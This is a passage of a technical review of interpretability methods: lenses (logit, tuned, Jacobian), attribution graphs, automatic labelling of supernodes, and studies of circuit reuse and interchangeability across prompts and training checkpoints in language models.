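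A probe can help to show whether a feature formed at a given checkpoint or the crosscoder only began to represent it then. Ge and colleagues trained a linear classifier at each checkpoint to predict from the activations whether a given crosscoder feature was active. The probe should do badly until the feature's decoder norm rises if the feature is really absent before then. If the probe does well while the norm is still zero, the crosscoder picked up the feature late. Across the features of a small crosscoder, the probe's error and the decoder norm had an average correlation of −0.87, so the norms usually track real changes in the activations. But a correlation over 32 checkpoints can stay this high even when the two measures differ by a checkpoint or two on when the feature starts, and that difference matters for dating it.

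Only a probe's improvement over its accuracy on the untrained network counts as something the network learned, because random weights preserve a good deal of information about the input. He et al. found that a probe for identifying which of two named people receives an object was already 93% accurate at step 0.

Apparent feature deaths need the same checks. In Stecher and colleagues' SAEs, the number of active features in the last layer of Pythia-160M fell from 612 to 39 between steps 80,000 and 120,000, while the model's loss kept falling. Training the final SAE on ten times as much data gave 38 features instead of 37, so too little SAE training did not cause the drop. The layer itself had changed, with its largest activation falling from 108 to 15 and its activity becoming concentrated in far fewer directions.

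By the end of training, however, replacing the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction harmed the model more than replacing them with their average. The SAE no longer described the layer, so we can't conclude that the layer lost more than 500 functions. A timeline should therefore show reconstruction quality at every checkpoint, and its lines should end where the reconstruction fails rather than fall to zero.

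## Drawing the computation on a single input

A timeline condenses thousands of texts into one line per feature. To see what a network does with one text, researchers take a single checkpoint and draw the steps between the prompt and the answer. A well-known example is the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", which a capable language model completes with "Austin". The prompt never mentions Texas. The model may work out the state first, or it may have learned to associate Dallas directly with Austin.

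### A grid of words

One way to look for the missing step is a grid with a column for each token and a row for each layer. Each cell shows the word that best matches the residual stream at that point. The entries below are invented to show the format:

| Layers | containing | Dallas | is |
|---|---|---|---|
| late | the | is | Austin |
| middle | location | Texas | Texas |
| early | (unreadable) | Dallas | (unreadable) |

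Reading the last column from bottom to top suggests that the model represents "Texas" before "Austin". Every cell uses the model's own vocabulary, so layers can be compared directly, whereas SAEs trained on different layers would each have their own list of features to match.

The oldest way to fill in the cells is the logit lens, from 2020. It applies the model's last step, the matrix $W_U$ that turns the final vector into word scores, to the vector $h_\ell$ from an earlier layer:

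$$\text{logit lens}(h_\ell)=\text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

At the last layer this is exactly the model's output, and at earlier layers it amounts to skipping the remaining layers. That often works in late layers, because each layer only adds to the residual stream and much of the vector remains at the end.

The logit lens fails where the model has not yet rotated its early representations into output coordinates (*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, 2026). *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) reports that the lens is biased towards some tokens, is unreliable in early layers, and doesn't work at all on some models, including BLOOM and OPT.

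Suppose a model has a two-word vocabulary, and in its last layer the first coordinate is the score for "Texas" and the second is the score for "Dallas". In a middle layer, the model represents Texas as (0, 1), and the remaining layers add (1, −1), which gives (1, 0). The final output is "Texas", but the logit lens shows "Dallas" in the middle layer because it uses the last layer's coordinates.

The tuned lens corrects this by training a linear map (plus a constant) for each layer, so that the layer's readout matches the model's final output. But the map learns whatever predicts that output. If "Texas" in a middle layer reliably leads to "Austin", the tuned lens can show "Austin" there instead of "Texas", the intermediate step that the grid was supposed to reveal.

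### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives. Here it gives the change in each coordinate of the final vector for a tiny change in each coordinate of $h_\ell$. The J-lens averages this table and inserts it before the last step:

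$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}_{\,t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell)=\text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

In the two-word example, $J_\ell$ swaps the two coordinates, so it turns (0, 1) into (1, 0) and the lens correctly shows "Texas". If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, the formula reduces to the logit lens.

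The average is over a thousand prompts, positions $t$, and positions $t'$ at or after $t$. Because it includes later positions, a cell can show a word that the model might produce later, not only the next one. Gurnee and colleagues average so that the lens picks up what an activation generally leads the model to output, rather than its effect in one particular prompt.

*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) points out that an average Jacobian need not behave like any of the Jacobians in it. For example, if a direction raises a word's score by 2 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 2 in the other half, the average effect is 0, so the lens misses a direction that affects the score in every context.

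Cells can safely be coloured by the rank of a chosen word, but colouring layers by the size of $J_\ell$ can mislead. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) shows that one can rescale the residual stream by a different factor at each layer without changing what the network computes. This changes the size of the entries of $J_\ell$, but the word rankings stay the same because the normalisation removes the factor.

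### Evidence that the words matter

The main evidence comes from swapping words inside the model. The prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" leaves a middle step unstated, identifying the animal, and the J-lens shows "spider" at that step. Gurnee and colleagues measured how much of the activation lay along the J-lens directions for "spider" and "ant", exchanged the two amounts and left the rest of the activation unchanged. If the two directions are the first two coordinate axes, for instance, (4, 1, 2) becomes (1, 4, 2). The swap changed the model's top answer from 8 to 6.

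They repeated this on 50 two-step factual prompts, each time using a random replacement of the same kind. The answer changed to fit the replacement on 54% of prompts for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The "ant" direction may already contain some "6", in which case the swap could change the answer directly. But swapping the middle step took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answers themselves, by a median of about 17 percent, which is good evidence for a real intermediate step.

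However, a word in the grid may have no effect on the task. In another experiment the model read a passage in Spanish, and "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens about equally often whatever the task. Swapping it for "French" changed the answer when the model was asked to name the passage's language or a famous author who wrote in it. When asked to continue the passage, the model still wrote fluent Spanish after the swap.

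A word missing from the grid also doesn't show that the model lacks the information. When the model continued text with lines of fixed width, it broke the lines in about the right place, so it must have kept track of their length, but no numbers appeared in the grid. Numbers did appear when the model was asked how long a line was. The J-lens also covers only concepts that are single tokens, and its readable content never accounts for more than 10% of the variance in the activations.

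### Which layers are readable

In Sonnet 4.5, the J-lens gives coherent words from about 38% to 92% of the way through the layers. Readouts from earlier layers are mostly noise, and those from the last layers just show the next token. The noise could mean that early layers don't contain concepts like those in the middle layers, or that the lens can't read them.

Gurnee and colleagues tested this without the lens. They replaced a country name in a sentence with a mixture of two countries' embeddings and varied the proportions. In early layers the activation moved smoothly from one country to the other, but from around layer 38 (with depth scaled from 0 to 100) it jumped at a threshold. The model's processing does change near that depth, although the lens could still be missing concepts in earlier layers.

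### Other models, and a failure on GPT-2

*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* reports replicating the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, an openly available model. In *Welcome to the J-Space*, Lin and Chanin (2026) also show the spider example working on a Qwen model, using a public viewer that covered 12 models by 10 July 2026.

In one reimplementation on GPT-2 small, the J-lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested. The test measured how highly each lens ranked the token that the model went on to predict, using 60 prompts. The logit lens had median ranks between 1 and 43, while the J-lens had median ranks in the thousands in early layers. Fitting the J-lens on 150 sequences instead of 30 made little difference.

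The J-lens is not meant to recover the next token, so this result is only limited evidence against it. Gurnee and colleagues themselves measured its next-token accuracy as near zero through most of the early layers. The test also used GPT-2, on which the logit lens works unusually well. But the J-lens also did worse than the logit lens on tokens up to five positions ahead, which are closer to what it is meant to recover. Leaving early positions out of the fit improved its ranks in early layers about twentyfold, which suggests that the massive activations described earlier distort the average, but it still did worse than the logit lens.

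The test shows that the J-lens isn't a better default for every model and purpose. It doesn't refute the main claim, because it didn't measure whether either lens finds an unspoken step such as "spider".

The J-lens's advantage over the logit lens can be small in other studies too. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) used both lenses to look for correct answers that the language model Minerva-7B held internally but did not give. In the middle-to-late layers, the J-lens found 25 and the logit lens found 21. The four extra answers ranked 8th or 9th with the J-lens and 17th to 21st with the logit lens, so the difference depends partly on the choice to count only answers ranked in the top ten.

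The lenses also suit different interventions. *MicroLens* (2026) reports that the two lenses' directions for the same word are nearly perpendicular up to layer 12 of its test model and converge only near the top. Adding the logit-lens direction at the last token makes the model output that word on at least 90% of items from about layer 7, whereas the J-lens direction does so only from layers 22 to 30. *MicroLens* recommends the J-lens for swapping facts inside a chain of reasoning. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the logit lens as mainly a decoding tool that is of little use for interventions, which seems too strong given these results.

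### Grids from two checkpoints

Gurnee and colleagues also compared a model before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. After post-training, words for the assistant's reactions, such as safety concerns, appeared while the model was still processing the user's message.

Between two checkpoints, a cell can change because the activation changed or because later layers changed, which changes $J_\ell$. Reading each checkpoint's activations with both checkpoints' lenses would help separate these causes. If "Texas" appears in the earlier checkpoint's activations only with the later checkpoint's lens, the model may have represented Texas before its later layers could use it. This check assumes that the residual stream did not rotate between the two checkpoints.

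### From a prompt to an attribution graph

The grid shows what is present at each point but not what produced it. An attribution graph addresses this with arrows that show estimated influence. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) builds one in several steps, each of which leaves something out.

**Replace the MLP blocks.** A transcoder is similar to an SAE, but it predicts an MLP block's output from the block's input instead of rebuilding a single vector. Its features can therefore stand in for the block. Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones:

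$$\hat y^{\,\ell}=\sum_{\ell'\le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

Here $a^{\ell'}$ holds the activations of the features at layer $\ell'$, and $\hat y^{\,\ell}$ approximates the MLP output at layer $\ell$. The replacement model is the original model with its MLP blocks replaced in this way. For an 18-layer language model, the best replacement model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, which excluded very easy cases.

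Matching the original model half the time is not good enough to explain a particular answer. For the prompt being studied, researchers therefore compute the difference between each MLP block's real output and the transcoder's output, and add it back as a fixed vector. The resulting local replacement model matches the original exactly on that prompt. Because the correction guarantees this match, it is not evidence that the two models reach the answer in the same way.

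The graph shows each correction as an error node, with arrows going out but none coming in. A thick arrow from an error node means that something important happened there that the transcoder did not capture.

As in Taylor's frozen drawings, the attention weights are fixed at their values on this prompt. The normalisation factors are fixed too, so the direct effect of one feature on another is linear. The graph can show that information moved from "Dallas" to the last token, but not why an attention head attended to "Dallas".

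Sometimes the graph leaves out a large part of the computation. Ameisen and colleagues traced how a model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The word "National" had almost no influence in the graph. They suspect that it mainly helped direct attention, which the method doesn't capture.

**Calculate the arrows.** The arrow from feature $s$ to feature $t$ has the weight

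$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ on this prompt, and $w_{s\to t}$ adds up all the linear routes from $s$ to $t$ through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. The incoming arrows of a feature add up to its input before the activation threshold.

Suppose a feature that promotes "Austin" has four incoming arrows. A "Texas" feature has an activation of 1.5 and a connection of strength 2, so its arrow has a value of 3. "Capital" contributes 2, "Dallas" contributes 0.5 and an error node contributes 0.5. The total is 6, so half of the input comes from "Texas".

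Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of arrows. A pruning algorithm keeps the nodes and arrows that most influence the output, directly or indirectly. In the example, a cut-off of 1 would leave two arrows that account for 5 of the 6 units. With their default settings, Ameisen and colleagues typically remove 90% of the nodes and lose 20% of the explained behaviour. Pruning loses the most from computations that combine many weak influences, because each influence can fall below the cut-off even if together they determine the answer.

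A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows, so researchers group similar features into labelled supernodes, such as "Texas". The published diagrams with a handful of boxes show these supernodes.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Lindsey and colleagues popularised the Dallas prompt in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), a companion paper about Claude 3.5 Haiku. In their graph, "Dallas" leads to a "Texas" supernode, which combines with features for capitals to promote "Austin". To test this, they suppressed the "Texas" features and activated "California" features in their place, and the model answered "Sacramento". If the model had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin, changing the state should not have produced the matching capital.

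Neuronpedia has a graph of the same prompt for Gemma-2-2B, a smaller model from Google, with 21 features that people sorted into five supernodes. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) gives this graph a completeness score of 0.70, meaning that 70% of the incoming influence on its nodes comes from grouped features, with more weight on nodes that matter more for the output. Its replacement score is 0.30. Only 30% of the influence from the prompt to the answer passes through the grouped features, so the supernodes can show the step through Texas correctly and still omit most of the computation.

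The Dallas example is also one of the successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimated that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Published graphs are therefore poor evidence of how often the method works.

### Adding up positions

A feature can be active at many token positions, and the graph has a separate node for each position. This is manageable for short prompts in language models, but image models have far more positions. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) traces features in FLUX.1, a diffusion model, which turns noise into an image over several steps. FLUX.1 has 1,024 image positions at the resolution used in the paper, and a graph that explains one image feature at one position and one step has about 10,000 nodes.

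They merge all the nodes for a feature by adding up its arrows:

$$\bar A_{i\to f^*}=\sum_p A_{(i,p)\to f^*}$$

where $p$ runs over positions and $f^*$ is the target feature. This leaves 900 to 1,000 nodes, and pruning reduces the number by a further factor of about 2.4. The sum preserves the total influence exactly, but Mazur and colleagues warn that it can hide cancellations between positions. A case with two features shows how:

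| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Sum | Sum ignoring signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A | +5 | −4 | +1 | 9 |
| Feature B | +2 | 0 | +2 | 2 |

The merged graph gives A a thinner arrow than B, and pruning might remove A altogether. Removing A at position 1 alone would lower the target's input by 5, more than removing B could. The merged arrow correctly shows the drop of 1 that would result from removing A everywhere, but it understates A's involvement. Printing both the positive and negative totals on the arrow, as +5/−4, would avoid this. Supernodes need the same treatment, since features in one group can have opposite effects on a target.

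### Labelling supernodes automatically

Grouping and labelling a graph by hand takes an experienced person about two hours per prompt. Birardi and Paulo automate this work with probe prompting. A language model writes four or five variations on the original prompt, and fixed rules assign each feature a role based on where it is active in them. A feature may detect one particular word, detect a family of related words, respond diffusely to a relationship, or promote an upcoming word. Features with the same role and name form a supernode.

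The variations can correct a first impression of a feature. On the Dallas prompt, one feature in layer 20 peaked on "is", so it looked like a detector for that word. On the variations it also peaked on "the" and "as", and each time the next word was "capital", so its label became "Say (capital)".

For the Dallas graph, the method grouped 458 of 1,182 features into eight supernodes, with a completeness score of 0.83 and a replacement score of 0.53. Both scores were higher than for the human version, but the method also used about 22 times as many features.

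Birardi and Paulo consider a set of labels correct if they can use it to swap one answer for another. They suppress the features labelled with the original city, state or capital, amplify those labelled with the new one, and count the swap as successful if the model's continuation contains the first fragment of the new answer. Attention can change during these tests. The abstract of the conference version, *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, reports 45,596 such interventions, while the preprint reports 44,596.

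| Prompts about | Pairs | Hits |
|---|---|---|
| capitals of US states | 2,450 | 72.8% |
| authors of books | 90 | 77.8% |
| founders of companies | 132 | 41.7% |
| first names of painters | 90 | 18.9% |

These are best-case figures. For each pair, Birardi and Paulo tried seven combinations of supernodes, searched for a better strength if the default failed, and counted the most successful attempt. Random features got a similar search and did worse in all four areas. With Dallas as the target and the other 49 states as sources, the automatic supernodes succeeded 40 times, the human ones 38 times, the most influential features 6 times and random features never. (The source states had automatic labels in both cases, because only Dallas had a human-labelled graph.)

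The labels therefore pick out features that can redirect the answer, and they did so about as well as human labels in the one case where the two were compared. Individual labels may still be wrong. If the "Texas" and "Austin" groups are changed together, exchanging their labels would not affect the result. Swapping a single group is a stricter test.

ADAG (Automatically Describing Attribution Graphs), another automatic pipeline from 2026, measures which parts of the input influence each feature and which outputs the feature influences, then clusters features with similar profiles. One language model describes each cluster, and another tries to predict the cluster's behaviour from the description. Labels are scored by how accurate these predictions are. This tests the wording more directly than a swap does, but a swap is still needed to check whether changing the cluster changes the answer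 as expected.

### Moving through one text

Grids and graphs usually explain a single answer, but reading a middle row of the grid from left to right also shows how the model's representation changes from token to token. Gurnee and colleagues found that in the readable layers, the top J-lens word stays the same across nearby positions much more often than chance. In early layers and the last few, it changes almost as often as it would if the positions were shuffled.

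In another experiment, a model received a list of animals. After "shark" alone, the J-lens showed loosely related words such as "whale", "submarine" and "ocean". After eight animals, it showed mostly animal words. A new word can change what the model represents about the whole list.

SAEs are poorly suited to following this kind of change. The SAE loss in the first section treats every activation vector separately, so shuffling the vectors in a text would not change the loss. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) argues that SAEs in effect assume that features at different points in a text are independent, although language-model activations depend strongly on what came before. The paper's alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, splits each activation into a part predictable from the earlier text and a new part.

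The split can reveal changes that are hard to see in the full activations. Suppose the activation is (5, 1) at one token and (5, −1) at the next, and the part predictable from the earlier text is (5, 0) both times. The full vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.92, so a map of them would show little movement. Subtracting the predictable part leaves the new parts, (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions.

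The predictable part tends to carry information that changes slowly, such as the topic, and the new part carries what the latest token adds. Lubana and colleagues report that their method finds the boundaries between events in a story and correctly parses garden-path sentences, such as "The old man the boat", which lead readers into a wrong first interpretation. Ordinary SAEs had trouble with both tasks.

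However, the split depends on how good the predictor is. A weak predictor leaves predictable information in the new part, so the model appears to react to a token when it is only continuing an earlier topic. If a jump shrinks with a stronger predictor, at least part of it came from the weaker one.

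## Comparing a component's role across many inputs

An attribution graph covers a single prompt, and graphs for different prompts nearly always differ. Suppose head A appears in the graph for one prompt but not the next. The network may have processed the second prompt in a way that doesn't involve what A does. Or A may have had the same role but a slightly weaker effect that fell below the software's cut-off. Or several components may have been equally good candidates for the graph, and the method included different ones each time.

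This last possibility arises because many methods search for a circuit, a small set of components and connections that produces a behaviour, by deleting whatever seems unnecessary. Suppose heads A and B carry the same information, so the network needs only one, and the method deletes any head whose removal changes the output by less than 0.1. On one prompt, removing A changes the output by 0.11, so the method keeps A and can delete B. On another, removing A changes the output by only 0.09, so the method deletes A and has to keep B. The two circuits share no heads, although the network did almost the same thing both times.

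Printing A's effect on both prompts, without a cut-off, would show whether its strength changed. To test whether the choice of circuit was arbitrary, one can keep only the first prompt's circuit, ablate everything else and run the second prompt. If the model still gives the same answer, and also does so with the prompts swapped, the circuits are interchangeable on these prompts. If either test fails, it is more likely that A plays a different role in each prompt.

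### Measuring reuse

Nobody can compare a thousand circuits by eye. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, use a measure called reuse. They extract one circuit $C_i$ for each of $n$ prompts and collect the components that appear in at least a share $P$ of the circuits. Reuse is the average fraction of a circuit that this shared set $S_P$ covers:

$$\text{Reuse}@P=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|S_P\cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

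In the example circuits {a, b, c}, {a, b, d}, {a, b, e} and {a, f, g}, component a appears in all four and b in three, so the shared set at $P=50\%$ is {a, b}. This set covers two thirds of each of the first three circuits and one third of the last, so reuse averages 58%. At $P=100\%$ the shared set is just {a}, and reuse falls to 33%.

When all circuits are the same size, reuse can also be calculated from presence rates, the share of prompts on which each component appears. It is the sum of the rates that reach the threshold divided by the circuit size, which here is (1 + 0.75)/3, again 58%. Reuse therefore gives no information about which components appear together.

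### Heads and blocks against neurons

Li and Subramani measured reuse on six tasks in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, using 1,000 prompts per task. The tasks were two-digit addition, true-or-false logic, questions about the colours of objects, easy science questions, hard science questions, and indirect object identification (IOI). In IOI, the model should complete a prompt such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to" with "Alice".

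For each prompt, they kept the 10% of components with the largest estimated effect on the answer. They did this once with attention heads and MLP blocks as the components and once with individual neurons. They estimated effects with two methods, EAP-IG and RelP. EAP-IG uses an averaged gradient, much like Ge and colleagues' estimate for features. RelP replaces the gradient with a signal propagated back through the network using different rules.

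High reuse doesn't show that a circuit has anything to do with its task. To test this, Li and Subramani zero-ablated a task's shared set and measured the drop in accuracy on that task. They then subtracted the average drop on the same task from ablating the other five tasks' shared sets. If ablating the addition circuit costs 60 points on addition, and ablating the others costs 20 on average, this specificity gap is 40 points. The results at $P=50\%$ were:

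| | Heads and blocks | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median reuse, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Median reuse, RelP | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Average specificity gap, EAP-IG | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Average specificity gap, RelP | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |

Circuits of heads and blocks are consistent across prompts but provide little information about the task, while circuits of neurons are specific to the task but vary a lot between prompts.

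Part of the high reuse follows from the size of the circuits. In Gemma 2 2B, a circuit has 24 of the model's 234 heads and MLP blocks. For addition, EAP-IG chose an average of 23.7 of the 26 MLP blocks and almost no heads. Picking 24 of the 26 blocks at random for every prompt would put each block in about 92% of the circuits, so reuse at $P=50\%$ would be 100%. Circuit size can't be the whole explanation, because in Llama-3.2-3B a circuit has 70 components and the model has only 28 blocks. But a reuse figure needs to be compared with a chance level calculated for the same mix of heads and blocks.

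The low figure for neurons is well above chance. If each circuit were a random tenth of the neurons, practically none would appear in half of 1,000 circuits. Ablating the recurring neurons also harmed performance far more, on average, than ablating a random set of the same size. On IOI, however, ablating them left accuracy unchanged.

Because the coarser circuits are only weakly specific, a component shared between tasks may be one that the network needs for everything. An earlier study found that the circuits for IOI and for a task about coloured objects had 78% of their heads in common, and treated this as evidence that the two tasks use the same algorithm. But Li and Subramani found substantial overlap even between addition and science questions.

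Even components found in only one task's circuit were mostly not specific to that task. In a stricter version of the test, which used only components present on every prompt, ablating the components exclusive to one task generally damaged the other tasks about as much as that task, or more. However, ablating the components exclusive to addition removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

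The choice of method changed the coarse circuits more than the choice of task did. Li and Subramani measured overlap as the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in either. For heads and blocks, EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task overlapped by 0.23 on average, whereas EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. EAP-IG's tendency to select MLP blocks raises the 0.56 figure, but RelP circuits for two different tasks also overlapped by more than 0.23, at about 0.38. A figure that uses different methods in different panels could therefore show a large difference that isn't in the network.

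Sparse autoencoder features were about as specific as neurons but were reused far less than heads and blocks, so they did not combine the advantages of both levels. In Gemma 2 2B, the only model in which Li and Subramani tested them, average reuse was 17.3% for features and 9.4% for neurons, compared with at least 91% on every task for heads and blocks. The study did not cover larger models or multi-step tasks.

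### Reuse during pretraining

Li and Subramani also followed reuse through the training of OLMo-2-1B, at ten checkpoints in a run of about 4 trillion tokens. They used heads and blocks as components, with EAP-IG and a threshold of 95%, so the results are not comparable with the 88.6% above. Reuse was highest during the first 32 billion tokens, at 44% to 67% depending on the task. It fell mostly between 76 billion and 399 billion tokens. For the rest of the main training stage, reuse was 19% to 26% for IOI and at most 19% for the other tasks.

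A natural interpretation is that a young network processes all prompts in much the same way and later learns to treat them differently. This would fit the early phase that Ge and colleagues describe, in which the model mainly learns how often tokens occur. However, accuracy on addition, the science questions and the colour questions stayed near chance for most of the main stage, so the circuits found for these tasks during that time don't show how the model solves them.

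The threshold may also exaggerate the decline. If ten components each appear in 96% of circuits at one checkpoint and in 94% at the next, all ten drop out of the count, although their presence rates have barely changed. Plotting every component's presence rate at each checkpoint would show whether this happened.

Reuse sometimes rose with training. A final stage on curated data raised accuracy on the colour questions from 38% to 98%, and their reuse rose to 30–33%, while reuse on IOI fell to 7%. These results come from one training run, and nobody tested whether the circuits for different prompts had become less interchangeable. The network may have acquired more redundant routes, which would give the method more arbitrary choices between them.

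### Circuits that look different but do the same job

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested directly for interchangeable circuits. In their main task, the prompt repeats a sequence of words, as in "A B C D … A B C", and the model should continue with "D". The words are unrelated, so replacing common words with rare ones doesn't change the task.

They drew words from four bands of training-data frequency and added a control condition that mixed the bands. For each condition, they ran three independent extractions on each of five Pythia models, which ranged from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, producing 75 circuits. The extraction method, ACDC, goes through connections one at a time and deletes those whose removal hardly changes the output, so each circuit is a set of connections between heads and blocks, not a set of components.

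The circuits showed some signs of specialisation. In the four larger models, those for rare words were slightly bigger, and circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands. In Pythia-1.4B, the average overlap was 0.39 between repeated extractions from one band and 0.37 between bands, so most of the variation appeared even when the band stayed the same.

When Bayat Makou and colleagues ran each circuit on the other bands, its accuracy was on average 2 to 3 percentage points lower than on its own band. In models above 70M, two circuits were either both right or both wrong on a given prompt 78% to 93% of the time. This was no more common for circuits from the same band than for circuits from different bands. They also transplanted the residual stream at the last token from one prompt into another. In the same models, the output followed the transplanted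 state at least 94% of the time, whether or not the two prompts came from the same band.

The average obscures an exception in Pythia-1.4B, where circuits from the two lower bands reached 92.1% accuracy on the two higher ones, but circuits from the higher bands reached only 71.7% on the lower ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to size, since the bigger circuits for rare words contained most of the connections in the others. That is plausible, but it means the circuits are not fully interchangeable.

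Word frequency did have one clear effect. The logit lens showed that the model's predictions for rare words settled 78% to 90% of the way through the layers, compared with 61% to 72% for common words. The model seems to do the same computation for both, but to finish it later for rare words, which a circuit diagram would not show.

#### A shared core

The connections that appear in all five conditions form a strict core. In Pythia-1.4B, this core achieved only 14% of the accuracy of the full extracted circuit. Adding every connection that appears in at least three conditions closed at least 99% of the gap between the core's accuracy and the full circuit's, both in Pythia-1.4B and in every other model above 70M. The extracted circuit kept 79% to 99% of the whole model's accuracy in the three largest models.

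The strict core performs so badly because of redundancy. If heads A and B can each do the same job, but each appears in only some of the circuits, the strict core includes neither head and so can't do that job. A looser core is likely to include at least one of them.

Another result is harder to interpret. The paper defines "band-specific" connections as those that appear in only one condition, and reports that adding them to the strict core helps the other bands 81% to 97% as much as their own. But in each of the five models, adding them raised accuracy by as much as the gap between the strict core and the full circuit. The added set may therefore have included connections that several bands share, which would be expected to transfer. The tests of whole circuits don't have this problem.

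#### Testing the boxes or the arrows

Bayat Makou and colleagues say that most circuit studies use a looser test than theirs. The looser test keeps all of a head's outgoing connections if the circuit contains at least one of them. For example, a diagram might show one arrow leaving a head that feeds 50 later components, but the test would leave all 50 connections working.

The looser test makes incomplete circuits look much better. It raised accuracy by 85 percentage points for the strict core of Pythia-1.4B, from about 12% to about 97%, and by 22 points in Pythia-70M. If a circuit has passed only the looser test, there is evidence for the components in its diagram but not for the particular connections between them.

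#### Would the tests detect a real difference?

Finding no difference means little unless the method can detect one that exists, so Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of each prompt indicated whether to copy a word from the prompt or answer from a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of them, ablating attention heads impaired only copying and ablating MLP blocks impaired only recall from the table, so the two rules clearly used different components.

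The same procedure detected this difference in all six models. Repeated circuits for one rule had an overlap of 0.79 and transferred almost perfectly to each other. Circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.21, and the connections specific to one rule didn't help with the other. This is good evidence that the procedure can find a large difference, but it doesn't show that the procedure would find two partly overlapping mechanisms in an ordinary language model.

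A smaller replication used subject–verb agreement. Connections specific to one band helped the other bands 94% to 99% as much as they helped their own, and the looser core again recovered nearly all the accuracy. But circuits for rare words were not consistently bigger, and the imbalance between rare and common words reversed in four of the five models.

The study is also limited to one family of models and one way of varying the input, with only three extractions per condition because the 75 circuits took about 736 hours of GPU time. Each circuit includes or excludes a connection at all token positions at once, so the test cannot detect whether two bands use the same connection at different positions. The study did not look for specialisation among the features inside a component. In the test with added connections, circuits did have an advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 points on their own band. This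 advantage disappeared under zero ablation, but zero ablation also reduced the larger models to near-chance accuracy, which leaves little room to see any difference.

### Common features in concept probes

Work on concept probes, which read a concept from a model's activations, found a similar pattern of a common core with differing peripheries. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) built attribution graphs that explain a probe's score instead of the next token. They studied probes for toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness, mainly in Gemma 2 2B.

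The graphs varied between prompts, but across 100 prompts per concept, the features that best predicted the probe's score appeared 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature. Palit and colleagues conclude that many different circuits converge on one core.

This is weaker evidence for a core than the transfer tests provide. A random feature from a large dictionary is absent from most graphs, so a feature could appear six times as often and still be missing from most of them. Features that are active more often also have more chances to become good predictors. Nobody ran one prompt's graph on another prompt, so the result shows that some features recur, but not that the varying peripheries are interchangeable.

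### Present on every prompt, but irrelevant to the task

A component with a high presence rate may still have little to do with the task. In the sentiment graphs, the most informative feature appeared in 87 of 100 cases, but its activation was almost identical for positive and negative texts. Palit and colleagues suggest that it detects the kind of text rather than the sentiment. A feature in the reasoning graphs distinguished between prompts better, appearing for 71 reasoning prompts and no prompts that needed only recall.

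When Li and Subramani ablated the 256 features that appeared on at least half of the IOI prompts in Gemma 2 2B, the model still got every answer right. But ablating each prompt's own top features lowered the log-probability of the correct name by 12 to 20 nats. They conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that determine the name differ from prompt to prompt. A diagram of only the shared features would therefore omit those that determine the name.

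Matched control prompts can help to separate the two. In *Every Component Is a Lookup*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) traced contributions backwards through GPT-2 small on IOI prompts and found that components in the first layer received a lot of credit on every prompt. They then used controls in which a third name replaces the repeated one, which removes the task but keeps the sentence nearly the same.

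Earlier experiments had identified the IOI circuit. On the controls, the circuit's components in layers 2 to 6 appeared 30 to 70 percentage points less often among the inputs to its later heads. First-layer components appeared about as often as before. Chen and colleagues compare these first-layer components to a bias term, a constant that the network adds whatever the input.

The comparison was less clear for layers 7 and 8, where the circuit's components lost only about 15 points, while components outside the circuit lost up to 19 in some layers. Chen and colleagues also kept only controls on which the model no longer ranked the original answer first, and this selection may have made the drops larger.

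### Families of prompts

Bayat Makou and colleagues describe work by Franco and colleagues (2026), who traced a separate circuit for each IOI prompt in GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B. The circuits fell into groups called "prompt families", and different sentence templates led to systematically different circuits. The templates might differ, for example, in the order of the two names.

This doesn't contradict the results on word frequency, because a new template changes the structure of the prompt and may require a different computation. Franco and colleagues did not test whether circuits transfer between families, so some families could still be interchangeable. They found that a head that copies names can carry different internal signals for different templates while keeping its overall role, so finding the same head in two diagrams doesn't prove that the computation is the same.

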